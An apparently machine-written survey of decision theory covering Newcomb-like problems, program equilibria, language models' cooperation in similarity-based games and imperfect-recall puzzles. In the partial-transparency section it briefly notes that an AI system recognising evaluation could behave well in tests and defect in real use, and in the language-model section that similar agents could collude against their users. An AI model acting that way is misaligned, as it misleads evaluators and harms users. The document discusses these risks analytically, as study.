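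CDT uses the buyer's probabilities from before he considers his own choice. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would take box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would take neither. Then:

- P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂
- P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

The two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so under CDT he should buy it. Once he has paid, he will believe, as the seller does, that the box is probably empty.

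They then make the expected loss certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The causal buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other event, so he expects to lose $0.25 on it. He pays the $0.20 to cancel, although he would have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

The seller only has to predict the buyer slightly better than chance, which answers an objection causal theorists could raise, that nobody can predict a causal agent this well. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least a cent, but loses about a cent on average. People are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61% more often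 than it lost. A buyer who used a truly random coin could escape the basic scheme, but the seller could watch for coin tosses and empty the boxes if she saw one.

Another reply is to accept the Monday payment. Causal agents already change their minds in Newcomb's problem, where they would pay to commit to one box before the forecast but take both after it. Causal theorists can also hold that a sequence of choices is rational if each choice is rational when the agent makes it. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a causal agent has a reason to change its mind in Newcomb's problem, because the forecast ends its control over the money, but that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

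One proposed repair, requiring ratifiable acts, doesn't help a buyer without a coin, because none of his three options is ratifiable. Choosing a whole plan in advance avoids the Monday payment but doesn't prevent the loss when there is only one offer. The most promising repair lets the buyer hold several probability functions at once, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is. If he judges each option by its worst case across these functions, he buys nothing, yet he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He can therefore respect dominance without falling for the scheme, but he no longer assigns a single probability to each state.

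### Where the theories intervene

Causal graphs make it easier to see how the theories are related. Kenny Easwaran's 2021 classification sorts Newcomb-like problems by the opportunities they offer for causal intervention. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) sorts the theories themselves. Its graph of Newcomb's problem has separate nodes for the agent's decision rule and the act it produces, and the forecast depends on the rule.

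EDT conditions on the act, which is evidence about the rule and therefore about the forecast. CDT intervenes on the act, which cuts its link to the rule and leaves the forecast unchanged. FDT intervenes on the rule, so the act and the forecast change together.

A theory can also be updateless, and select a rule without first conditioning on what the agent has observed. This matters when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second only if she forecasts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Combining the two distinctions gives six theories:

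| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| FDT that conditions on observations | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

The fifth row shows that FDT combines two separate ideas. Choosing a rule instead of an act is enough to get the million, because the agent's rule is a cause of the forecast. Cooperating with a twin takes more, because physically changing one agent's rule doesn't change its twin's, even if both came from the same source code. The agent also has to treat its rule as an abstract object that both run, so that changing it changes what both agents do.

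MacDermott and colleagues also ask how an agent could learn the graph it needs. An EDT agent can observe what happens to similar agents who choose each act. A CDT agent could run an experiment that assigns acts at random, provided that the predictor can't foresee the assignments. The researchers know of no way for an FDT agent to learn its graph, even in principle. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since it needs only observations and disagrees with FDT mainly in problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

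### How the predictor works

Newcomb's problem usually leaves out how the predictor works. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) thinks this is why the debate has lasted 57 years, and describes a predictor that someone could build today. The predictor sorts people by attributes such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then looks up how often people in each category took one box in earlier trials.

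In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor sometimes guesses at random, it can correctly predict 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, far above the 50.05% accuracy at which EDT starts to recommend taking one box. Neal argues that taking both is clearly rational here, because a person's choice in the room changes neither her height nor the records.

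EDT recommends taking just one box because the agent doesn't know her category or how the predictor treated it. If she knew, her choice would tell her nothing more about the opaque box, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes, whichever category she was in. An evidential theorist can reply that the agent has to choose with the information she has, but it is uncomfortable that she already knows what EDT would advise if she knew more.

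Neal treats near-perfect prediction differently, arguing that for human beings it would require simulating the person's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation would be conscious too, and the person choosing could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the forecast. Suppose she thinks each is equally likely and wants the original to get as much money as possible. Taking one box then has a 1/2 chance of putting $1,000,000 in the original's box and a 1/2 chance of giving up $1,000, so even CDT recommends it. Neal concludes that CDT is right in both scenarios. This simulation argument is weaker for software, because someone might predict a simple program by analysing its code, without running anything that could wonder whether it is a simulation.

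Sjölander asks which theory a policymaker should teach to a whole population. Let x be the small sum and z the large one, and let Δ be how much more often the predictor would forecast "two boxes" if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. If the agents' beliefs are accurate and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, CDT brings in more money when

Δ < x/z

With the usual sums, x/z is 0.1%. EDT does better than CDT if more than 0.1% of the forecasts would change, and otherwise CDT does at least as well.

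Two equally accurate predictors can give different values of Δ. Neal's predictor is right 77% of the time and forecasts "one box" for about 31% of people. Teaching people a new decision theory would not change their categories, so Δ would be 0 until the records were updated. EDT would earn about $311,000 per person and CDT $1,000 more. Another predictor might reach the same 77% accuracy by running a slightly faulty copy of the agent. Its forecasts would change with the agent's theory, so Δ would be 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54. EDT would earn $770,000 and CDT $231,000.

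An agent that follows FDT takes one box against the faulty copy. It should take both against Neal's predictor, unless the people in the records reason as the agent does. It therefore gets the larger sum in both cases, provided it can tell which kind of predictor it faces.

### Judging the act or the agent

Several of these disputes would end if people knew how the predictor works. Its method determines whether teaching someone CDT would cost them the million, whether a seller can profit from a buyer who follows CDT, and whether an agent can observe the same causes of its choice that the predictor used. For software, developers can often check whether the prediction came from a copy of the agent, from its code or from statistics about similar systems.

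No fact about the predictor would settle the Bomb case, because everyone already agrees on what is in the boxes and how it got there. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a way of choosing by how well agents who use it do on average, counting the situations they avoid by using it. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on that test. He prefers to compare the theories' results in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it, and there CDT usually does better. He admits that he can't prove his test is the better one. Sjölander's measure doesn't settle the dispute either, because a causal theorist can agree that teaching EDT would make people richer and still hold that the rational act is to take both boxes.

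A developer may not need to settle which decision theory describes ideal rationality. Barnett separates that question from the question of which theory to program into an AI. In choosing what to program, a developer can legitimately ignore a problem that the system will never face.

Schwarz adds that a designer can change what an agent wants instead of how it chooses. With the payoffs used earlier for the twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose each twin values the other's payoff as much as its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2 to each twin, mutual defection 0, and each mixed outcome 1. Cooperating is better whatever the other twin does, so even a causal agent cooperates. A causal agent with enough pride will also refuse to pay a blackmailer. An agent built this way would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz doesn't mind, because he thinks such problems practically never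 arise in a world like ours. That assumption is less safe for a program whose developers can run it in advance.

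## Can agents that read or resemble one another cooperate?

Selfish agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. If two programs can read each other's code, each can make its cooperation depend on what it finds there, which can give even a causal agent a reason to cooperate. Agents that can't read each other may still know that they tend to decide alike, but this resemblance alone gives a reason to cooperate only to an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

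Most work on the subject uses the payoffs of the earlier twin prisoner's dilemma with 1 added to each, which doesn't change what either player should do:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

### Programs as moves

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which the players submit programs instead of choosing acts. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an act. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player gains by submitting a different one.

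His main example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, even if the players meet only once.

Critch argues that causal decision theory is not an adequate framework for such programs, because each program benefits from its cooperation before it outputs anything. A causal decision theorist can reply that the real choice is which program to submit. That choice does affect the other program, which reads the submitted code.

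Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, game theorists' term for a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Roughly, programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff it could guarantee itself, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

But his equilibria are fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code, or writes the program in Python while the other uses C++, the two programs no longer match and both defect. A player could submit a list of acceptable programs instead, but would have to identify them all in advance.

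### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced comparing code with searching for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

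It is hard to guess what FairBot does against itself, since each copy seems to wait for the other. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first. The two programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which misled the agent in the five-and-ten problem. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B "the second FairBot cooperates":

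1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then so are A and B separately, and by step 1 both are true.
3. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove step 2. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable, so both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate.

This argument doesn't require identical code. Two FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do many that rely on different axioms. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. If a player submits a defecting program instead, FairBot can't prove that the program will cooperate, so it defects and the player gets 1 instead of 2.

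A program's default action matters a great deal, however. Two programs that each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect will both defect, even though such a program seems friendlier than FairBot. The same argument, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", shows that each will find a proof that the other defects.

Another weakness of FairBot is that it gets only 2 against a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

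PrudentBot needs an extra axiom for this second proof. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. To prove that no such proof exists, PrudentBot has to assume that arithmetic is consistent, which the axioms of arithmetic can't prove.

No real program can search through every possible proof. Critch showed that two FairBots that consider only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. His theorem covers any two programs that cooperate if they find a short enough proof that the other cooperates, provided each raises its limit sufficiently for opponents with longer code. But the required limit may be too high for a computer to search in practice.

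### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also simulate its opponent to see how the opponent acts. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another and they never end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solved this problem with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates what its opponent does against it and copies that action.

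When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain ends after 1/ε runs on average, or 100 runs if ε is 1%. The last program in the chain cooperates and every program above it copies that choice, so both players are certain to cooperate.

To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose that the opponent cooperates with probability x. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and the opponent's expected payoff is

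1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)x) − x = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x

This increases with x whenever ε is below 1/2, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. It can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, except that it responds to the simulation instead of the previous round. He also gives a general method for turning strategies for repeated games into programs for a single game. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that his program also cooperates with FairBot, so players don't have to agree beforehand on whether to use proofs or simulations.

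*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes simulation as more practical than proof, but simulation can still be slow. With several opponents, each simulation starts several more, so they can multiply faster than they end. One remedy is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that they all stop at the same depth. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows.

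### Commitments that refer to each other

Economists have found similar results for promises and contracts. A shop that promises to match any rival's price has made a conditional commitment. Such commitments can be circular. If two shops each promise to charge $1 less than the other, they cannot both keep their promises.

In 2010, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and two colleagues proposed a model without such circles. Each player's commitment depends on the other's commitment, not on the act that results from it. They proved that in two-player games, voluntary commitments of this kind can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself.

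Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes (2012) studied contracts that refer to one another's text. They wrote each contract as a formula of arithmetic with a code number that other contracts could mention. They proved a folk theorem for players who know each other's payoffs, and found a smaller set of outcomes for players with private information. Critch points out that no computer can evaluate such contracts in general.

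Folk theorems show that cooperation is possible but don't guarantee it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and very unequal outcomes can be too. For example, the players could commit to a fair coin toss between mutual cooperation and an outcome in which only the second player cooperates. The first player would then get 2.5 on average and the second 1. The second player would do no better by refusing, so this is also an equilibrium, and the players still have to agree on which one to play.

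### Partial transparency

Most agents will know something about each other's programs, but not everything. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each program a list of programs that its opponent might be, with a probability for each. A "transparency map" determines which list each opponent program produces. If the list always gives 100% to the opponent's actual program, the model is the same as Tennenholtz's. If every opponent program produces the same list, a program learns nothing about its opponent from it.

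A version of FairBot for this setting adds up the probabilities of the listed programs that it can prove would cooperate, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 60%, and the list gives 70% to a program that provably cooperates and 30% to one that always defects, this version cooperates. It then gets nothing if its opponent is the defector, so unlike the original FairBot, it can be exploited.

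Duclaux and colleagues also identify when partial information is useless. A player has what they call undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. If both players can do this, and neither randomises over programs, the program equilibria lead to the same outcomes as the Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

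The opponent's information therefore has to reveal how the program will act in the real game. A program that can tell tests from real interactions could cooperate in every test and then defect in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues see the same risk in AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them. They leave open whether cooperation that is possible with some transparency always remains possible with more.

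### Language models that read and write strategies

Language models can read code without proving anything about it, though they make mistakes. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It still scored 84.2% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't simply recognising famous strategies by name. The models did worse on programs that use random numbers.

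That accuracy could be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose a program cooperates whenever it predicts that its opponent will, and it is right with probability r about both cooperators and defectors. An opponent then gets 2r on average by cooperating and 3 − 2r by defecting, so it should cooperate if r is above 75%. But nobody wrote the 239 programs to fool a language model, whereas a player who wanted to cheat would look for a program that the model misreads.

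In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote their own programs. Each pair of programs played ten rounds, and then each agent could see the other's code and write a new program. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to maximise it without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

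The programs inspected each other's code most in the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs soon became simpler, and many agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which responds to past moves. Since each match had ten rounds, ordinary reciprocity can explain much of the cooperation. The experiment shows that models can write strategies and adapt them to an opponent's code, but it is a weak test of whether they reach the equilibria Tennenholtz described, which do not require repeated play.

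### Similarity without code

Agents can also cooperate with much less information than each other's source code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022), each agent sees only a number that measures how much the two agents' policies differ. An agent can cooperate when the number is low and defect when it is high. A player who instead submits an agent that always defects raises the number and loses the other agent's cooperation, so even a player who follows causal decision theory has a reason not to submit one.

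This reason disappears if the similarity is a fixed fact that the agent's choice can't change. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* proposes an equilibrium concept for that case. Let b be the similarity of two players in a symmetric game, between 0 and 1, and let u(x, y) be the payoff from playing x against y. A player who considers switching from strategy s to s′ assumes that the other will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep to s. Both playing s is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative s′,

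u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s)

If b is 0, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the players are exact copies and must choose the strategy that is best when both follow it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. A player who defects alone gets 3, and the other gets 0. Suppose a player who switches action expects the other to make the same switch with probability b and otherwise not to change. Switching from mutual cooperation to defection then has an expected payoff of b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b, which is no better than 2 if b is at least 1/2. Switching from mutual defection to cooperation has an expected payoff of b × 2 + (1 − b) × 0 = 2b, which is better than 1 if b is above 1/2. Above 1/2, then, mutual defection is not an equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is the only one.

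This agrees with the earlier result that EDT recommends cooperation only if the other player makes the matching choice more than 75% of the time. Here, similarity is how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if the agent does than if it doesn't. A player who matches 75% of the time cooperates with probability 75% if the agent cooperates and 25% if it doesn't, so the similarity is 50 percentage points.

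Similarity equilibria don't always exist. In one version of the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose a price from 2 to 5, and the cheaper seller takes customers from the other. This game has no similarity equilibrium when b is between 0.4 and 0.5.

Meulemans and colleagues define two equilibria without reducing similarity to one number. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about itself and about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given how similar the agents really are.

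Embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth provably come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. Reaching an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions. Without them, an agent can keep defecting because it falsely believes that the others would not match its cooperation.

Causal theorists reject both concepts as standards of rationality. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* uses the similarity equilibrium mainly to describe how language models behave, and doesn't try to settle that dispute.

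### How language models respond to a similarity score

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent language models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas when they have no information about how similar the other agent is to them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models, which were told to maximise their own points and that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to theirs. The percentage ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and each model answered ten times at each step.

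| Model | Response as similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%, always cooperate at 100% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both acts at every level |

The six models in the first row reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. Several results suggest that they were weighing the payoffs. Raising the benefit of the other player's cooperation lowered the theoretical threshold from 50% to 20% or 10%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate at much lower similarity scores. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number made no real difference, as the theory predicts. Gemini's switch to cooperation became sharper with more reasoning effort. The models' written reasoning mostly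 concerned their own payoff and rarely the total for both players.

The same reasoning also shows how much a model's choice depends on what it takes "similar" to mean. At 80% similarity, Claude Haiku once valued cooperation at 1.6 and defection at 1.4. It treated the score as the probability that its opponent would make the same choice, and assumed that the opponent would otherwise do the opposite. On that reading, cooperation has the higher expected value only above 75% similarity. Other models assumed that an opponent who didn't copy them would defect, which lowers the threshold to 50%. In another answer at 80%, Haiku reasoned that both players would see that defection dominates and would therefore defect. That is CDT's answer, and GPT 5.4 mini gave it even at 100%. All of these are intelligible ways to reason, but a model can't tell from a single score which one its opponent uses.

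The prompt itself caused some of the cooperation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When the researchers described the same scores as differences instead of similarities, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only at a difference of 0%.

A model that can calculate expected payoffs correctly may still rely on a similarity score without checking whether it is evidence of anything. The clearest sign of this came when the researchers told the models that the score compared random die rolls or coin tosses that an outside process had assigned to each agent. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as the score rose. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these scores, but even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

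The researchers then computed real similarity scores from how often two models gave the same answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. These scores were low, and the models mostly defected, for an average payoff of 1.02. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they gave much higher scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. Overestimating similarity raises payoffs when both players do it, but it leaves a model vulnerable to any opponent that defects. Even successful cooperation can be unwelcome, because similar agents could collude against their users.

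### Similarity inferred from play

Models can also estimate similarity from behaviour. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied agents based on general-purpose AI models in simple social dilemmas. The agents saw the full history of their games with each other, or of each agent's games against the same third parties. When they planned ahead, they consistently settled into stable cooperation in games where classical game theory predicts mutual defection.

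The proposed explanation is that an agent infers from the record of play that it and its partner behave alike, and then reasons like the embedded Bayesian agents described earlier. This record is better evidence of similarity than a percentage in a prompt, because the agent can see what its partner did in similar situations.

But this planning method builds in EDT, because an agent that uses it treats its own choice as evidence. The experiment therefore shows more about what the models predict than about which decision theory they would choose for themselves.

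## How should an agent choose when it does not know where, when or which copy it is?

An agent can know everything about a game except its own place in it. A copy that starts up without memories may not know whether it is the first or the tenth, and a person may lose track of the time. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, and game theorists study it as imperfect recall, which means that a player sometimes lacks information it had earlier. This uncertainty can seem to give an agent a reason to abandon its best plan even when nothing unexpected has happened.

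### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he must spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

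If he plans to take any exit he sees, he gets 0, and if he plans to drive on every time, he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance at each exit. Let p be the probability that he drives on. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

He sets off and comes to an exit. Under his plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two thirds of his trips, so he gives the first a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Suppose he now reconsiders, and picks a new p for this exit and any later one. Its expected value is

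3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (p + 4(1 − p))

Keeping to 2/3 is worth 1.6 and switching to 1/3 is worth 1.8, so he switches. Yet a driver who used 1/3 from the start would average only 1. He knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, and his preferences have not changed.

If he had planned on 1/3, his beliefs at the exit would have been different and he would have wanted to switch again. The only probability he would not want to change is 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19, less than that of his original plan.

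Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. On their analysis, a driver at an exit controls only what he does there. He should therefore hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed at 2/3 and compare his two present options:

- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- Drive on: 3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

He is indifferent between driving on and exiting, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. He would have a reason to depart from any other plan. If he had planned to drive on less than two thirds of the time, he would now prefer to drive on, and if he had planned to drive on more often than that, he would prefer to exit.

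The driver who switched to 1/3 was inconsistent about what he could change. He took his 2/5 probability of being at the second exit from the old plan, but assumed that the new plan applied at both exits. Exiting more often gives a better result at the second exit, but it also makes him less likely to get there. Piccione and Rubinstein had considered a similar solution, which treats the driver as a series of separate selves, and showed that he then has no reason to abandon the best plan. Researchers still disagree about whether someone halfway through a plan can revise all of it or only the next step.

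A driver who follows EDT can't treat his choice at the other exit as fixed, because his choice here is evidence of what he does there. But every trip passes at least one exit, so he may believe that reaching one gives him no evidence about how the trip will go. If he does, each value of p is worth 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar, and 2/3 is still best, so he keeps to the plan. CDT and EDT both support the plan here, but they rely on different beliefs.

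### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers know the disagreement over those beliefs from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga published in 2000. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

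Elga argues that when Sleeping Beauty wakes, her confidence that the coin landed heads should be 1/3. If it landed tails, she wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and can't tell the two days apart, so she should think them equally likely. If someone told her it was Monday, she should be 50% confident of heads, since the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. The three possible wakings (Monday with heads, Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails) are therefore equally likely, and only one of them goes with heads.

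David Lewis answered 1/2, because Beauty was certain on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking gives her no news about the coin. But Lewis also held that on learning it was Monday, she should become 2/3 confident of heads, even if nobody had tossed the coin yet. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, gives halfers a rule that avoids this by keeping Beauty's probability for heads at 1/2 whether or not she learns what day it is. The corresponding rule for thirders multiplies the probability of each possible world by the number of wakings in it, then rescales. If tails meant 999 wakings, a thirder would wake up 99.9% sure of tails.

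A pair of bets devised by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock and analysed by Briggs shows why the decision theory matters. On Sunday Beauty can take a bet that wins $16 on tails and loses $13 on heads. At every waking, she can take another that wins $11 on heads and loses $9 on tails. If she accepts every time, she loses $2 however the coin lands, because she gets −13 + 11 on heads and 16 − 9 − 9 on tails.

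The Sunday bet is attractive on anyone's view. On waking, a halfer who follows CDT treats her choice at any other waking as fixed and values the second bet at 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = $1, so she takes it. A halfer who follows EDT reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts on both days. The bet is then worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 18 = −$3.50, so she refuses it.

Briggs found a second pair of bets that guarantees a loss for a thirder who follows EDT. The Sunday bet wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, and each waking bet loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. Taking them all loses $2 however the coin lands.

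| Beauty's view | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, halfer | +$1.00 | −$6.50 |
| CDT, thirder | −$2.33 | −$2.33 |
| EDT, halfer | −$3.50 | −$3.50 |
| EDT, thirder | −$8.33 | +$1.67 |

A policy of accepting either waking bet is worth −$3.50 when evaluated on Sunday. EDT with halving gives the same value. CDT with thirding gives that value divided by 1.5, the average number of wakings, so the two combinations always agree on whether to accept. CDT with halving leaves out the second waking, and EDT with thirding counts it twice.

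For the test to be fair, the bookmaker must know no more than Beauty, so Hitchcock has him sleep and wake when she does. If he offered the second bet only on Monday, she could infer the day from the offer.

Briggs proves that the two sound pairings are safe from every set of bets of this kind, assuming that Beauty is certain she will choose alike at wakings she can't tell apart, that her choice is no evidence about the coin, and that a bet affects nothing except its stated payoff. EDT needs a further restriction. If Beauty sees a red light at one waking and a green light at another, with the colours assigned at random, what she does under red is still evidence of what she would do under green, though the two situations differ. In some problems with this kind of symmetry, a bookmaker can exploit a follower of EDT whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

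### When a plan survives each test

Both pairings extend to any game in which a single agent forgets things. In the general version of thirding, the probability of being at a given point is the chance that the agent's plan leads there, divided by the expected number of visits to points that look the same. The general version of halving assigns probabilities to whole courses of events and counts each one once, however many such points it contains. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) sets out results on these pairings from Piccione and Rubinstein, and later from Oesterheld and Conitzer. The best advance plan always passes the test of EDT with halving, and any plan that passes that test also passes the test of CDT with thirding. An agent using either pairing therefore never has a reason to abandon the best plan.

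But an agent that follows CDT may also have no reason to abandon a bad plan. Suppose two copies of a program see the same screen and must each choose A or B without communicating. They earn 1 if both choose A, 3 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If the plan is to choose A, a copy that follows CDT stays with A because it would earn nothing by switching alone. A copy that follows EDT chooses B because it treats its own switch as evidence that the other copy will switch too.

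If one screen instead reads "morning" and the other "evening", the EDT test in its standard form, like the other test, approves a plan of choosing A on both screens, because it varies only what the agent does at points that look the same. In general, the two tests approve the same plans if no situation can recur within a single run of the game.

In some cases, passing a test is enough to show that a plan is best. When all the agent's decision points look alike, only the best plans pass the test of EDT with halving. Conitzer shows in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that thirders who follow CDT get the best payoff, as judged in advance, in games where the payoffs from separate wakings add up, while halfers who follow CDT sometimes don't. An updateless agent would skip the tests and follow the best advance plan wherever it found itself, if it could work out what that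 plan was.

### Programs that share no memory

Tewolde and colleagues list several reasons why software may need to forget. The law may forbid a driving assistant from storing information about the driver. Many instances of a program may run at once without access to each other's information, and it can be useful to treat them as one agent that keeps forgetting. Developers also use forgetting to save computation. The first programs to play no-limit Texas hold'em poker better than any human planned with simplified versions of the game that left out unimportant details of the past.

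An agent that does not know where, when or which copy it is may need to randomise, whereas a single agent with perfect memory never strictly gains from doing so. Suppose a recommendation system runs on thousands of phones, out of contact with its developers for a day, and is meant to find out what people like. If every copy follows the same fixed rule, they all show the same content and the developers learn little. If the copies share a random rule instead, they show different content.

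Imperfect memory also makes the best rule much harder to find. An agent with perfect memory can find it in time polynomial in the size of the game. Without perfect memory, even deciding whether any plan reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method works for every game. This is true even when all decision points look alike and no course of events is more than three steps long. The problem is hard because the probabilities of a repeated choice are multiplied together, which makes the expected payoff a polynomial, such as the driver's 4p − 3p². Any polynomial can arise in this way, and maximising polynomials is hard in general.

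Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, give a fuller picture of the single-agent case:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a plan can come close to a given payoff | NP-complete |
| Find a plan that passes the EDT test | polynomial time for moderate precision, PLS-complete for very high precision |
| Find a plan that passes the CDT test | polynomial time for moderate precision, CLS-complete for very high precision |

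PLS and CLS are classes of local search problems, in which one improves a solution step by step until no small change helps. Researchers think these problems are easier than NP-complete problems but that no polynomial-time method solves them in general. The result for EDT at moderate precision assumes a fixed number of options at each decision.

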